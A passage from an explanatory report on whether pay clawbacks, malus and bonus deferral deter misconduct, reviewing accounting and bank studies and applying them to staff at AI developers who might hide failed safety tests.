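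Chan and colleagues reduced this problem by matching companies on many of these features and comparing how each one changed over time. But matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as a new finance chief who both introduces a clawback and cleans up the accounts. The researchers calculated that such a difference would have to change the odds of adoption by a factor of about 4.6 to overturn their finding that companies switched methods. That makes the finding fairly strong, though a major scandal or change of leadership might change the odds that much.

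Measuring misconduct is also difficult. Researchers had earlier found that companies corrected their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. However, executives who could lose pay over a correction have a reason not to admit an error. Similarly, a fall in reported safety incidents at an AI developer could reflect less reporting rather than fewer incidents.

### What has happened since Rule 10D-1

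Rule 10D-1 provides a better test because it forced clawbacks on companies that had not chosen them. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare those companies with others that had already adopted clawbacks voluntarily. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and released their earnings sooner, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025).

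This suggests that the threat of losing pay can lead executives to spend more on preventing errors. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be hiring more safety testers. But the researchers measured effort. Accounting errors often surface late, so it will take years to learn whether misreporting has fallen. The companies that had waited for the rule may also have responded differently from the volunteers to other events after 2022.

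Investors seem to have expected some benefit. The same researchers found that shares in newly covered companies rose by about 1% to 2% around key SEC announcements. *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) found a smaller rise of 0.6% when the SEC proposed the rule. These gains reflect what investors thought the rule was worth to shareholders, so they are weak evidence of whether a similar rule at an AI developer would protect the public.

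Few companies have recovered pay under the rule. Macy's recovered $600,000 in executive bonuses in 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses. Gallagher, an insurance broker, reports no notable increase in clawbacks. Executives may stop worrying about a penalty they rarely see enforced, though rare penalties can still deter people, and better accounting might leave fewer errors to punish.

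### Experiments with bonuses

Researchers can assign pay schemes at random in an experiment, which avoids the problem of companies choosing their own policies. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, asked participants to choose investments for an imaginary bank. One group earned a bonus in proportion to any positive return. A second group had the same bonus, but capped. The third group lost its bonus if the investment failed in the next period, a form of forfeiture, rather than a clawback, that bankers call malus.

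Participants took less risk when their bonus had a limit or when they could lose it. When the researchers then paid bonuses only to people whose investments met a high target, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

The cap on bonuses also seems to have reduced effort. Participants could solve arithmetic problems to reveal more investment options, but nearly 20% of the group with capped bonuses did not attempt any, compared with 9% of the group with ordinary bonuses and 7% of the group that could lose its bonuses. Malus therefore seems better than a cap for a company that wants employees to be careful without working less.

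Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran another experiment with 253 people. Limits and malus again reduced risk-taking, but the effect was much weaker when participants had to outperform their peers to earn a bonus. Participants took less risk when the bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss.

The payments in these experiments were small, so the size of the effects may not carry over to executives with millions of dollars at stake. But the problem with high targets and competition probably carries over. An AI developer that rewards its staff for launching before a rival could lose much of the benefit of its recovery policy. Alphabet's performance stock units also reward outperforming other companies, though over three years rather than at a single launch.

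### Loan officers in India

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tested bonuses on 206 bank loan officers in India. The officers made 14,369 decisions on real loan applications from the past. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay the officers for results.

The basic scheme paid officers 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 rupees for declining a loan, and nothing for approving one that went bad. A second scheme paid a bonus for every loan they approved, and a third rewarded good loans and penalized bad ones. The average payment was about one and a half times the typical officer's hourly wage.

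Compared with the basic scheme, rewarding good loans and penalizing bad ones raised profit per approved loan by up to 3.5% of the typical loan's size. Paying for every approval cut profit by up to 5%. This supports the idea behind compliance criteria, that people take more care when their pay depends on the quality of their decisions.

The researchers also delayed some payments by three months. With the delay, officers rewarded for careful work put 5% to 14% less effort into checking applications, but paying for every approval also did less harm. Deferral seems to weaken whatever a payment encourages, whether care or haste. An AI developer might therefore do best to defer launch bonuses and pay promptly for finding safety problems.

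In some sessions the researchers imitated a clawback by giving officers 200 rupees they could lose through bad decisions. The officers checked applications more carefully and lent more cautiously, though the effect on profits was modest.

The most worrying result for an AI developer is that officers with strong incentives to approve loans gave applicants better credit ratings, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan. They did so even though the ratings did not affect their pay and the researchers had told them that staff running the experiment would never review the ratings. Loans approved under a lax bonus scheme could therefore look safer on paper than loans approved under a strict one. Similarly, employees who gain from a launch might rate a system as safer than it is without lying, and a recovery policy aimed at fraud would not cover them.

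### The Justice Department's evidence

In its midterm report, the U.S. Department of Justice said the Pilot Program was "generating positive results" and changing corporate behavior. Its main example was an unnamed company where internal reports rose after the company added compliance to annual reviews and ran a publicity campaign.

The example cannot show that the pay measures reduced misconduct. Suppose internal reports at an invented company rise from 100 to 150 a year. If employees commit 500 violations in both years, the share reported has risen from 20% to 30%. But if violations have risen from 500 to 750, the share reported is still 20% and misconduct has increased.

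The campaign and the attention that follows a criminal settlement could also have encouraged employees to report. To separate their effects from those of the pay measures, a company could introduce the measures in some divisions a year before others, while running the campaign everywhere. Independent auditors could then check a random sample of transactions in each division, so the company would not have to rely on employees' reports to measure misconduct.

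The department also noted that almost every company it encountered had compliance criteria in its pay system or was considering pay policies that took compliance into account. This shows that the idea has spread, but the Criminal Division mostly encounters companies it suspects of crimes. Some of them may have had these criteria when the misconduct occurred. To judge whether the criteria prevent crime, researchers would also need to know how common they are at companies that never come under investigation.

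None of this shows that the program failed. The department reported only 20 months after the program began, and some corporate crimes take longer than that to discover. Its examples are better evidence of changes in companies' written policies than in employees' conduct.

### Will employees demand higher fixed pay?

Employees who could lose part of their pay may ask for a higher salary in return. Something similar happened when the European Union and the United Kingdom capped bankers' bonuses in 2014 at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) reports that, at major UK banks, fixed pay rose faster the following year for bankers close to the 200% limit. Their total pay grew about as fast as their colleagues'.

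Only about 4% of the bankers who received bonuses were that close to the limit. But a post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, describes some evidence from six large UK banks that rules deferring bonuses raised bankers' total pay.

By contrast, Dambra and the other researchers found no increase in chief executives' pay under Rule 10D-1, and some companies tied more of that pay to performance measures the rule covers (Richter, 2025, *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*). One likely explanation is that a bonus cap costs every banker who reaches it, while a clawback costs an honest executive very little. If the head of product at the hypothetical Company A had a 1% chance each year of wrongly losing a $500,000 bonus, an extra $5,000 a year would cover the average loss.

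Extra salary also does not remove the deterrent if the bonus stays the same size. The head of product would still lose $500,000 for hiding failed tests. But if the company moved $300,000 of the bonus into salary, only $200,000 would remain at risk, and the deterrent would weaken. An AI developer competing for scarce researchers might agree to such a change, so an examiner should compare pay before and after a company adopts a recovery policy.

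Harris and colleagues also describe a theoretical model in which a bank subject to a clawback rule can restore excessive risk-taking by paying a bonus that rises faster than its share returns. Stock options like those Meta granted its executives in 2026 can have a similar effect, though there is no evidence that Meta intended them to offset its recovery policy.

### Can insurance remove the penalty?

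A penalty will have little effect if someone else pays it. Suppose the hypothetical Company A could cancel $8 million of its head of product's shares for hiding failed tests, and an early launch would earn that person $800,000. Hiding the tests would lose the head of product money on average if the chance of losing the shares was above 10%. If insurance or a promise from the company covered 80% of the loss, the chance would have to be above 50% for the same to be true.

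The SEC's Rule 10D-1 forbids listed companies from insuring or indemnifying executives against the loss of pay they should not have received, as White & Case's *SEC (Finally) Adopts Clawback Rules* explains. The rule covers only accounting corrections, so it would not stop a company from promising to compensate an executive who lost shares over a safety failure.

Insurers have reason to be careful about covering deliberate fraud, since cover would encourage it. The objection that insurance can offset a pay penalty is therefore stronger for careless supervision than for falsified tests. A company can also offset the penalty without insurance by granting the employee new shares, as TD Bank's later award to Leo Salom could have done. An AI developer could address both problems by banning reimbursement in its recovery policy and requiring the board to approve any new award to someone who has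 lost pay.

### Do very wealthy founders care?

A $500,000 bonus is about 0.003% of a $16 billion stake, like those held by Anthropic's co-founders. For an engineer with $2 million of shares, the same proportion would be about $60. Losing even $8 million would make no practical difference to such a founder's life.

Executives may also not be motivated by money. The lawyer Mary Kohler, who advises life science companies, argues that founders focused on a mission can see regulations as trivial until they understand how breaking them could threaten that mission. She suggests that compliance efforts work better when they fit what people already care about. She supports clawbacks after misconduct but doubts that the threat of one always deters it.

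The experiment with loan officers gives this view some support. Officers who earned a bonus for every approval still turned down some applications, which suggests they cared about their reputations or careers. But the experiment did not test how very wealthy people respond to a fine, and a founder may have less reason than a bank employee to worry about a career.

This objection is convincing for founders but much less so for their employees. At the hypothetical Company A, the head of product could lose about half of their bonus and shares. A founder who wanted to hide failed tests would usually need help from people like that, and the threat of penalties could make them refuse. Founders would probably care more about losing authority over releases than about losing pay.

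### When harm is slow or disputed

The research on clawbacks is mostly about errors that a company can eventually identify. When a company corrects its accounts, it has a date, a sum and a reason to review executives' pay. The loan officers' decisions were even easier to judge, because more than 90% of defaults came within the first five months of a loan.

Harm from an AI system may take much longer to appear. A company might release a model with a weakness that nobody exploits for years. When someone does, the developer could blame the user, a customer who removed the safeguards, or another company that modified the model. Even when harm appears quickly, the dispute over who is responsible can be long. OpenAI was still contesting California's account of the company's responsibility months after the Hugging Face attack.

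Suppose Company A could cancel $8 million in shares held by its head of product at any time in the next three years. The table shows how much the head of product would lose on average after misconduct, depending on what the company has to discover. The percentages are invented to show how much timing and proof matter.

| What triggers the loss of shares at the invented Company A | Chance that it surfaces within three years | Chance that the company can then prove who was responsible | Average loss |
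|---|---|---|---|
| A correction to the accounts | 60% | 90% | $4.32 million |
| Harm from a released model | 20% | 40% | $640,000 |
| A false test report, with regular audits of test records | 50% | 80% | $3.2 million |

If the company waits for harm before imposing a penalty, the average penalty is smaller than the $800,000 that the head of product would gain from an early launch. Auditing test reports makes the average penalty about five times as large without changing the number of shares at stake, and it lets the company act before anyone gets hurt.

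The lessons about accounting clawbacks therefore apply best to the parts of an AI developer's work that leave reliable records. A false test report resembles a false set of accounts, because an auditor can compare it with the original data. But people who decide to release a dangerous model may have reported every result truthfully and misjudged the risk, and the research gives little reason to think that the threat of a clawback would improve their judgment.
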